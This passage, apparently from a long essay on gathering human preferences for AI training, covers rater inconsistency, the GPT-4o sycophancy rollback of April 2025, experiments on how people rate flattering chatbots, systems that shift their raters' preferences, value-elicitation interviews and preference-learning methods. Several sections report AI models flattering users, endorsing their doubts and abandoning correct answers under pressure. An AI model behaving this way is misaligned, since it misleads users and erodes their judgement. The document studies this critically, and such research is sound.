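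Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore exclude the views of people who are genuinely torn. Suppose 100 people compare a direct answer about euthanasia with a cautious one. Forty always prefer the direct answer, 20 always prefer the cautious one, and 40 see the merits of both and choose each half the time. The direct answer wins 60% of comparisons, a lead of 0.41 in the Bradley–Terry score. If the developer removes the 40 ambivalent people, the direct answer wins 67% and its lead grows to 0.69. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings would then overstate how settled the question is among the public.

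Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters say they are unsure, and reviewing flagged people and questions before excluding them. They also suggest a routine check in which 5% to 8% of each person's items are repeats, separated from the originals by at least 20 other items. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

With the recommended 15 to 20 repeats per person, such a check can identify only the most erratic raters. If a developer excluded everyone who scored below 80% on 20 repeats, about one in six raters who would repeat 85% of their answers in the long run would be excluded by chance. The developer could instead repeat the same few questions with every rater, which would show much more precisely which questions produce unstable answers, and then ask people why they had changed their minds.

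## The ChatGPT update trained partly on thumbs-up ratings

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which takes even less effort than the ratings in PRISM. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an extra training signal for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much.

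### What happened in April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and the fuller one cited above on 2 May.

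The thumbs ratings were one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination might have contributed to sycophancy. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift, but it did not estimate how much of the shift came from the ratings.

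Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision. Its user trials relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault that came partly from training on users' immediate approval.

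OpenAI then announced that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to offer some users an early trial. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

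### How approval becomes flattery

Suppose the woman who cares for her father argues with her brother about sharing the work and hangs up on him. She asks a chatbot whether she was right. Training on her rating could then encourage flattery in three steps:

1. The chatbot replies that she was right to stand up for herself, and she gives it a thumbs-up. The rating records how she feels before she has spoken to her brother again.
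2. A reward model fitted to many such ratings learns that replies taking the user's side tend to earn approval.
3. Training makes such replies more likely for everyone, including people who would later wish the chatbot had challenged them.

If her brother stops helping and she comes to regret the call, her thumbs-up stays in the data. Unlike the BITE extension, an ordinary thumbs-up button doesn't collect second ratings after related events.

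Training can also turn a slight preference among users into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 55% of users prefer a flattering reply and 45% prefer a candid one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering reply's score is 0.2 higher. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, a model that flattered half the time would now do so 88% of the time.

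Other reward signals can prevent this if they carry enough weight. In another invented example, a reply's reward is

total = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score.

Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. On the main signal alone, the candid reply leads by 0.4. Weighting the main signal at 0.7 and thumbs at 0.3 cuts that lead to 0.1. A different change that took 0.2 off the original lead would also leave the candid reply ahead. But if developers made both changes, the flattering reply would win by 0.1. Changes that look harmless separately could combine in this way to produce a sycophantic model.

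### How people rate flattering answers

Whether people prefer flattery depends on the alternative. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the instructions given in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot treated the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite.

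After talking to the supportive chatbot, people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its replies higher and trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

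These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the higher ratings may mainly show that people dislike being told they behaved badly. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been right, so greater confidence was not necessarily a mistake.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did include an ordinary chatbot. They assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy first, an ordinary one with no special instructions, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly pressed each version to abandon its answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

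In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether flattery affects what people choose. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

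| Comparison | Study | Ratings of the more agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive or condemning | Cheng and colleagues | Quality 9% to 15% higher |
| Ordinary or accuracy-first | Naveed and Fain | On a five-point scale, respect 0.8 higher, satisfaction 0.6 higher, trust 0.5 higher |
| Sycophantic or ordinary | Naveed and Fain | No significant difference |
| Sycophantic or ordinary | Conlon and Schwardmann | Less useful and less enjoyable |

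Approval seems to rise as a chatbot becomes less challenging, then level off or fall. If so, ratings would discourage candour without rewarding ever more flattery. But the ordinary chatbots in these studies were already fairly sycophantic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, 62% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's initial view. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the content and the tone, so it is also unclear whether people dislike candour itself or the way a chatbot expresses it.

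The ordinary chatbot still moved people away from their first inclinations. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by about one standard deviation. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap. The ordinary chatbot also reduced errors on questions with correct answers. It probably had these effects because it mentioned considerations people had missed, even while agreeing with them. Few of the decisions involved how participants saw themselves, so the result may not apply to a family quarrel.

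Other experiments found more harm. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one told to give examples that fitted the user's guess, and both made people overconfident. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most participants couldn't tell a sycophantic chatbot from another one while solving a technical problem, and rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. If people don't notice the difference, asking them for more ratings won't reveal it.

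### The case for ratings from real use

Ratings from real use have advantages over paid judgements. Hired raters can judge whether advice on fixing a computer program looks sensible, but the user can run the program. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also bring problems that developers wouldn't think to include in a test, and OpenAI said it had not recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

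ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. If one in a thousand rated a single reply each week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week, about 15 times the number of prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' reward-model dataset.

The GPT-4o case partly supports listening to users. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem, which the company recognised over the weekend while monitoring signals that included user feedback. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps to expose subtle changes in tone or style.

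Using ratings to find faults is different from using them as a training target, though. If many people give a thumbs-down to replies about medication, staff can read those conversations and discover that the model is giving outdated doses. An unrepresentative or impulsive rating then wastes only some staff time. When the same rating feeds directly into the reward, training encourages whatever earns approval. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doubted that developers understood all the ways it could go wrong.

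### When a system changes the people who rate it

Even when a user's preferences stay the same, ratings can fail to capture them. A chatbot may also change what people want. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. Someone who gets used to a chatbot that always takes her side may start to expect the same from her brother and rate candid replies lower than she once did.

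Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone when her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. By their account, a model trained with RLHF may influence its raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or withholding information. It can do this without planning to manipulate anyone.

Their example of Bob, whose rating of conspiracy videos jumps from −100 to +100 once he has seen one, can show what happens when developers keep asking. If the system stops showing him the videos for one step, he returns to his original view. Now suppose that developers ask Bob for his rating every month and retrain the system on his latest answer:

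- In the first month he answers −100, so the system shows him no such videos.
- In the second he comes across one by accident just before the survey and answers +100.
- From the third month on, the system shows him the videos, and he answers +100 every time.

He would return to his original answer after a month without videos, but a system that follows his latest report never gives him that break. Because his reports are now perfectly consistent, a developer would probably record a lasting change of values. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining, where a person whose preferences the system has locked in may ask for more of the same.

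Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, could help or harm. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets more attention at first but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next step chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. The same would be true of flattery that people soon tire of. Bob's case is the reverse, because converting him raises ratings only later. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if people would give higher ratings on average after being influenced, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence them.

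Repeated reports could still reveal a sudden change. If millions of people started to prefer more agreeable answers in the week of an update, the timing would suggest that the update was the cause. Gradual drift is harder to attribute, since people's views also change for other reasons. Developers would need a comparison group, such as randomly chosen users who keep the earlier version.

Suppose 30% of users in each group initially want a chatbot to support them rather than challenge them. Three months later, 50% of those with the new version and 35% of those with the old one want this. The first group's reports alone show a rise of 20 points. By comparing the groups, researchers would attribute 15 of those points to the new version, but they would miss any influence that both versions share. Measuring that would require a group that used no chatbot, and many people would be unwilling to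 stop using one for months.

Even a perfect comparison can't establish whether the influence was bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. If Bob had hated the idea of piano lessons but come to love them after the first one, his ratings could also have gone from −100 to +100, and few people would object to the teacher who persuaded him to try.

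## Longer reflection as an alternative to short reports

A user can give a thumbs-up in a second and may never think about the reply again. Ryan Lowe, the former OpenAI researcher who thought it risky to train on such ratings, helped to develop a different method, in which people discuss what matters to them in a particular situation before the developer records a value. The idea is that people often know their values only vaguely, so one careful conversation should reveal more than many quick answers. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that conversation helps when it concerns the kind of decision a developer wants to predict.

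### From a slogan to a value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value more narrowly than Schwartz does, as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and sees as part of living well. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, checking that it is open is merely practical, but looking for a place that suits an intimate conversation may express a value.

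They tested their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 Americans who were representative of the country in age, sex and politics:

1. Each participant picked a difficult request to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should take into account.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant, asking about similar choices in their own life and what they had paid attention to.
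3. GPT-4 summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could correct.
4. GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
5. When most voters agreed, the researchers recorded a link from one value to the other. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, so a value gained more from beating one that had itself beaten others.

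The whole process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 links. For example, participants agreed that sparking a child's curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline after reading a story about someone who had worn themselves out with routines until an interest in astronomy made the effort easy.

Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Two comparison groups of 300 people used pol.is, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's, and they rated that process lower. The methods differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show whether the interview, the stories or the cards led to the higher ratings.

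One published transcript shows how someone can approve a card that fits her badly. A woman began by saying that abortion was murder. GPT-4 asked about her own life, and she described a time at college when she thought she was pregnant. Her card said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her the card would guide only its conversations with her, and she accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". But the researchers wanted a shared set of values for training a model. The card leaves out both her condition and her belief that abortion kills a child.

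Klingefjord and colleagues exclude such positions to find the personal value behind the slogan. This makes agreement easier to reach, but it may remove what a participant cares about most.

### Discussing examples before judging them

It is hard to check whether people who feel represented really are, but a prediction of their judgements can be shown to be wrong. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested whether conversation helps a language model predict a person's judgements. In its system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a person criticises a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. GPT-3.5 then generates guesses about which features the person is relying on and suggests others, and the person says whether they matter. People can revise their comments if they change their minds. Finally, the person answers a question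 about the example with the most uncertain prediction, and the system uses the whole conversation to evaluate new cases.

In one study, 21 people judged whether an on-screen agent was behaving respectfully as it picked apples in orchards with different owners. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 cases. Blair and colleagues compared their system with a version without the reflective discussion, and with small neural networks trained only on labels.

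| Source of the prediction | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% correct (16 minutes) | 65% correct (18 minutes) |
| Same system without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| 30 labels from the same person | 59% (about 8 minutes) | 79% (about 7 minutes) |
| 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The times for 30 labels are estimates based on how long people took to complete 50 labels. In the first study, the percentages weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%.

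Reflection improved predictions by 9 and 12 percentage points. For respect, it also gave better predictions than the person's own quick labels, probably because participants meant very different things by "respect". One participant looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. For the car, 30 quick labels gave much better predictions than the conversation and took less than half the time. The conversation needed only four to six examples, which would help if examples were scarce, but here people could label dozens in minutes.

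The improvement need not mean that people discovered their values. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, entered the loop for revising their views, so most of the benefit probably came from participants telling the model more about features they were already using. Participants also labelled the cases straight after the conversation, and some had redefined respect in response to the system's suggestions. If the system suggests that clearing rubbish is respectful, and a participant agrees and labels the cases accordingly, the model's predictions will match her labels even if she has dropped the idea by the following week.

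### An hour about life in general

A longer interview should predict people's decisions better if depth alone is enough. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI system interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten broad questions about their lives and personalities, then three to five follow-ups tailored to their answers. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

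GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%. The interviews did contain information about personality, since adding the follow-ups raised GPT-5's accuracy in guessing a participant's Myers–Briggs type, with two guesses allowed, from 33% to 54%.

Su and colleagues had a second AI model examine the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. This is plausible, since someone can talk for an hour about loyalty without revealing whether she would report a friend who had cheated in an exam.

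The participants in Blair and colleagues' studies discussed cases very similar to the ones they later judged, which may be why 15 minutes helped there but an hour did not help in Su and colleagues' study. Su and colleagues recommend brief questions about concrete trade-offs and past behaviour. They had already tried something similar by asking 26 participants four fixed follow-up questions, such as one about a time they had broken a rule, but these didn't improve predictions either. Participants answered each dilemma only once, so it is unclear how well even a perfect model could have predicted their answers.

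### A month of casual chat

An assistant could instead infer values from ordinary conversation, without asking about them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied this with their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit. Twenty people in their twenties each had eight or nine conversations, over 24 days on average, with "Day", a chatbot told to behave like a curious friend. A language model then read the chats and predicted each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. In a two-hour interview, participants compared the predictions with the answers they had given themselves and read the model's reasons.

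The two sets of value scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58. On the six-point scale, the model matched people's own answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would match exactly 16.7% of the time and come within one point between a third and half of the time. A typical person's answers would be a harder baseline to beat, since most people rate kindness to those close to them above power. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire.

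The model tended to give low ratings to values that participants hadn't mentioned. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have realised that he had given his first answer without much thought, or he may have given up something he believed because the explanation was fluent. The model also had some successes. One participant realised from its answers that she had misread questions, and another thought she had chosen too many middle ratings out of habit.

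Casual chat has more in common with frequent short reports than with guided reflection, which in this study began only at the interview. None of the researchers behind the three systems repeated the process weeks later to see whether people would reach the same conclusions. Su and colleagues describe an earlier project by Park and colleagues that did retest people. In that project, AI agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers at a large fraction of the rate at which people repeated their own. The retest covered the survey answers, so it doesn't show whether a second interview would have produced the same account of a person.

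### Second thoughts and first preferences

Even a few minutes of reconsideration can remove some contradictions. In an experiment described in *Fallible but improvable*, a paper for a 2026 conference, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of pairs. They then rated every case again in one of three ways. Each person's inconsistency score is the sum of the gaps between their paired ratings, from 0 to 25.

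| How people reconsidered | Average score before | Average score after | Average person's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Paired cases side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| Side by side, after judging whether their first answers were consistent | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

Seeing the cases together helped significantly more than seeing them separately. The extra question about consistency had no significant further effect. Some people recognised a contradiction but left it in place. Of the pairs that people had rated inconsistently, 46% became fully consistent, 30% kept the same gap and 7% ended up with a larger one.

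This is good evidence for letting people reconsider their ratings, since they became more consistent without anyone telling them which answer was right. But a person who rated two equivalent cases 2 and 5 can become consistent by settling on either number. Seeing the cases side by side also makes it easy to copy a rating across without thinking about either case. Both rounds took place in one short session. Testing the same people on new cases a month later would show whether they had adopted a principle or only made their earlier answers match.

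Reconsideration can't help someone who has no view to reconsider. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, propose CoPref, a model of how people form preferences while talking to an AI agent. Their example is buying hiking boots. A beginner can state a budget when asked, may need to see some boots before knowing which style she likes, and can't have a preference about the depth of the tread until someone explains what it does. In the model,

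preferences after a turn = preferences before it + those that the agent's questions, examples or explanations made possible.

In a study by Saracay and colleagues, none of the 25 people shopping for a sweater could answer all ten questions about its features unaided. When people asked for examples, they then stated a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% when they asked for an explanation. Repeating the original question every week would have produced mostly guesses about these features. But the researchers counted any written preference as a success, so some of the new answers may have been guesses too.

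They also tested five language models on simulated shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94% of the time when it had a full list of the shopper's preferences, but shopper and model together found it only 28% of the time when the preferences had to emerge in conversation. In these conversations, no model exceeded 56% in any product category. The models asked many questions but rarely explained technical features. Newer models may do better.

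CoPref assumes that a shopper's ideal product is fixed from the start and that her preferences never change once formed. These assumptions matter more for values than for product preferences. Under them, an agent in the simulation can leave a shopper uninformed but can't talk her into wanting the wrong thing.

### When the interviewer shapes the answer

A real interviewer can change what people say without trying to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 Americans wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to move to another city for a better-paid job. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The researchers told the chatbots to support people's reasoning without recommending anything or promoting any value.

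After writing their advice, participants filled in part of Schwartz's questionnaire. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests such as achievement, and less to social concerns. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale and had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction, so interviewing more people or switching between these models would not cancel the effect. Asking participants what they thought of the chatbot wouldn't reveal the effect either, because their opinions did not predict how far they had shifted.

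Defenders of interviews can reply that the shift was modest and brief, so a developer could wait a day before asking people to confirm their conclusions. Questionnaires also influence people by leaving questions out. Waiting would protect less against deliberate persuasion, because its effects lasted at least two weeks in the earlier experiment with moral scenarios.

A more basic objection is that people may invent their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the first choice-blindness experiment in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the time they failed to notice the swap, and many explained why they had picked the face they had rejected.

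Moral opinions can be swapped just as easily without people noticing. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers. Of 160 participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that similar reversals still affected people's political views a week later. The effect was considerably larger when people had given reasons for the false answer.

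This is a problem for any method that asks people to elaborate and then approve a summary. If an interviewer misunderstands someone and asks her to say more, she may adopt the view the interviewer wrongly attributed to her. The fact that 89.1% of participants felt well represented is therefore weak evidence that their cards were accurate. Researchers could test this by changing one line on some participants' cards and counting how many object.

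People do notice some errors. In the political experiment, they corrected about half of the altered answers. Yun and colleagues asked participants how much AI-written opinions sounded like them, without saying how the AI had produced them. On a scale from 0% to 100%, opinions based on participants' own chats scored 77%, those based on random values 51%, and those written to be their opposite 35%. People can apparently reject a badly wrong description of their views, though a vague one may still seem half right.

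An invented reason can also become a real one if the person later lives by it. Where the reason came from may matter less to a developer than whether it predicts the person's later choices and whether the person still endorses it after learning how they came to hold it.

Interviews also favour people who explain themselves well. One participant in the self-driving car study decided several hard cases by "first instinct", and the quick choices of someone like that may reveal more than her explanations. Klingefjord and colleagues reduce this advantage by having GPT-4 write every card in the same format, and 97% of their participants ended up with one. The drawback is that everyone's values appear in GPT-4's words. They also found that the value most common among women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more votes came in. This suggests that experience can count for more than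 fluency, though it is only one value on one question.

### A long conversation checked by short reports

Long conversations and short reports have different weaknesses, so a developer could use each to check the other. Suppose an assistant has a long conversation once a year with the woman who cares for her father. It asks about real conflicts between her job and her family, shows her similar cases side by side and lets her correct its summary. She concludes that she should leave work whenever her father needs her, unless a colleague would have to cover for her at short notice. Unlike "family matters to me", this conclusion is specific enough that her daily life could contradict it.

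Over the following months, the assistant contacts her only after her job and her father have made competing demands. It briefly asks what she did and whether she thinks it was right, without reminding her of her conclusion. If her choices fit the conclusion in 12 of 15 conflicts, chance is an unlikely explanation, because coin tosses would match it that well less than 2% of the time. These 15 reports would be more useful for this purpose than hundreds of prompts sent at random times, most of which would arrive when there was no such conflict.

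A poor fit would not show which source was wrong. If she usually stays at work and regrets it, her conclusion may describe her values correctly while her employer leaves her little choice. If she stays and thinks that was right, her conclusion may instead describe the daughter she believes she ought to be. Either result would justify another conversation with her, but not automatically overwriting her conclusion.

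Stating the conclusion may change what she does, so the developer would also need a few weeks of reports from before the conversation. A second conversation some weeks later, with an interviewer who hasn't seen the first summary, would provide the retest that the three systems lack.

No one has yet shown that the long conversation is worth the time. Researchers could randomly assign some people to an hour of reflection plus occasional checks, and others to spend the same total time on short questions about concrete trade-offs. They would then try to predict both groups' decisions two months later and compare their accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. The studies so far suggest that reflection would help most where people mean different things by the same word, as they did with "respect", and that quick choices might work better where people already understand the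 options.

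## Separating lasting preferences from passing ones in training

A developer who has repeated short reports, but no long conversation to compare them with, can do more than average them. Psychologists have models that estimate how much of a report is lasting, and machine-learning researchers have training methods that allow for outdated, mistaken or situation-dependent answers. Each approach assumes something about why people's answers change, and the developer can rarely check that assumption from the answers alone.

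### Splitting a report into three parts

Latent state-trait models, which psychologists developed for repeated questionnaires, divide each report like this:

report = lasting part + occasion part + error.

The simple averaging model also included lasting preferences, passing states and response errors, but it treated the last two as a single source of variation. To separate them, researchers must ask at least two questions about the same thing on each occasion, because a bad mood lowers both answers while an accidental tap changes only one.

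Suppose an assistant regularly asks its users how much they want candour and how much they want to be challenged. The correlations between answers show how large each part is:

- Answers to different questions on different occasions correlate at 0.5. Only a shared lasting part can cause this, so it accounts for 50% of the variance.
- Answers to different questions on the same occasion correlate at 0.7. The extra 20% is the occasion part.
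- Answers to the same question on different occasions correlate at 0.6. The extra 10% is a lasting reaction to that particular question, such as a dislike of the word "challenged".
- The remaining 20% is error.

Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, applied latent state-trait models to a study of narcissism. The 114 working adults in the study received two prompts a day on ten weekdays to rate how well adjectives such as "glorious" and "powerful" described them at that moment. They answered 57% of the prompts. For the six adjectives combined, 81% of the variance was lasting, 14% was specific to the occasion and 5% was error.

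A model that left out lasting reactions to particular questions fitted these data very poorly. About 70% of the lasting differences in how people rated "envied" were unrelated to how they rated "glorious". An assistant that keeps asking the same question could easily mistake a reaction to the question's wording for a lasting preference.

The basic model also assumes that the occasion-specific parts of answers are unrelated to each other, although a mood at noon may last until three. *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* uses a version that allows carry-over between neighbouring occasions. In *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, Geiser, Bishop and colleagues (2013) adapted the models to many prompts at irregular times, the pattern an app usually produces.

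### Why bursts months apart are more informative

A two-week study can show only that a preference stayed the same for two weeks. If a woman's father is in hospital throughout, she may rate family highly at every prompt, which will raise the model's estimate of her lasting level. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines a trait as belonging to a person at a particular time, so the trait itself can change. Researchers can detect such a change only if they survey the same people again later.

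*Measurement Burst Design* describes the usual solution, which is to repeat short bursts of frequent questions at long intervals, such as once a year. For example, *The Effects of Stress on Cognitive Aging, Physiology and Emotion (ESCAPE) Project* describes a study in New York with four 14-day bursts over three years and up to 280 reports from each person.

*How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* (Keller, Yanagida and colleagues, 2025) summarises a burst study of older adults by Röcke and colleagues. For pleasant mood, 47% of the variance lay between people and 34% between moments. The other 19% lay between bursts, because people's typical mood changed from one burst to another. With a single burst, 66% of the variance would have looked lasting, although more than a quarter of that was temporary.

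The averaging formula therefore needs another term. If V is the variance between people, B the variance between bursts and W the variance between moments, k bursts of n prompts give

reliability = V / (V + B/k + W/(k × n)).

With the figures for pleasant mood, 50 prompts give a reliability of 0.70 in one burst and 0.91 when spread over five bursts. Values may change less than moods between bursts, which would reduce the advantage of spacing.

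A few prompts per burst may be enough to estimate a person's average. Shryock, Condon and Weston, in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, found that with about 14 reports per person, people's average emotions correlated at 0.50 with their averages a year later. For how much a person's emotions varied, they needed about 42 reports to reach the same correlation, and many questions never reached it. A developer will need far more data to measure how changeable a user is than to measure the user's usual level.

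### Giving recent choices more weight

If people's preferences have changed, a developer can reduce the influence of old answers. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version minimises

loss = −Σ γ^age × log P(chosen answer over rejected answer),

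where age is the number of time steps since the person made the choice and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a choice 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new one. This is the same rate of forgetting as in the updating rule of Tomašev and colleagues with λ = 0.05.

Son and colleagues tested their method on simulated changes in preference, not on people who had changed their minds. In one test, they gradually replaced American answers to survey questions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Their method then predicted the latest preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other tests, they switched abruptly from one automatic judge to another. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, their method led by as much as 20 percentage points. It also matched ordinary DPO when preferences had not changed. Adding the date to each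 prompt made little difference.

The method can adapt to sudden or gradual change, but it needs data from every period and, as Son and colleagues acknowledge, assumes that the latest preferences are the right ones to serve. If a user's latest answers are careless, giving them more weight makes the model worse. Adapting to change also takes more data. For a simple class of models, Son and colleagues proved a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods that assume fixed preferences need four times as many.

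### Allowing for random errors

Changed answers may instead be mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded choice has the same chance ε of being the reverse of the true one. If L is the ordinary DPO loss, their corrected version is

loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) − ε × L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the loss the developer would have calculated from error-free choices. To guarantee the same accuracy, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of choices are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

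Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by reversing 40% of the labels at random, then training a small model to write positive film reviews. The corrected method scored 0.99 on average, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. They also tested Llama 2 on dialogue, assuming an error rate of 10%. The corrected method improved the model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

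The film-review test suited the method because the researchers had made the errors random, but real errors often aren't. In the kidney studies, people changed their answers mostly on close pairs. Tired users probably also make more mistakes late in a session. A single error rate would therefore correct the easy, early choices too much and the difficult, late ones too little.

The two training methods can give opposite results on the same record. Suppose a user compares blunt and tactful advice 100 times, once per time step, and picks the blunt advice the first 80 times and the tactful advice the last 20. With an assumed error rate of 20%, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues treats every tactful choice as a mistake and estimates that she always prefers blunt advice. With γ = 0.95, the method of Son and colleagues estimates that she prefers tactful advice 65% of the time. Random error is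 very unlikely to have produced this order of choices, but the order can't show whether she changed her mind or began asking about more painful subjects.

### Recording the situation

A person may want blunt comments on a spreadsheet and tactful ones about her father's illness. If a developer doesn't record the topic, a switch from one to the other looks like a change of preference. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* describes the same problem in psychology. When researchers don't know the situation, the part of a report that varies by occasion combines the situation's effect on everyone with the individual's own reaction to it.

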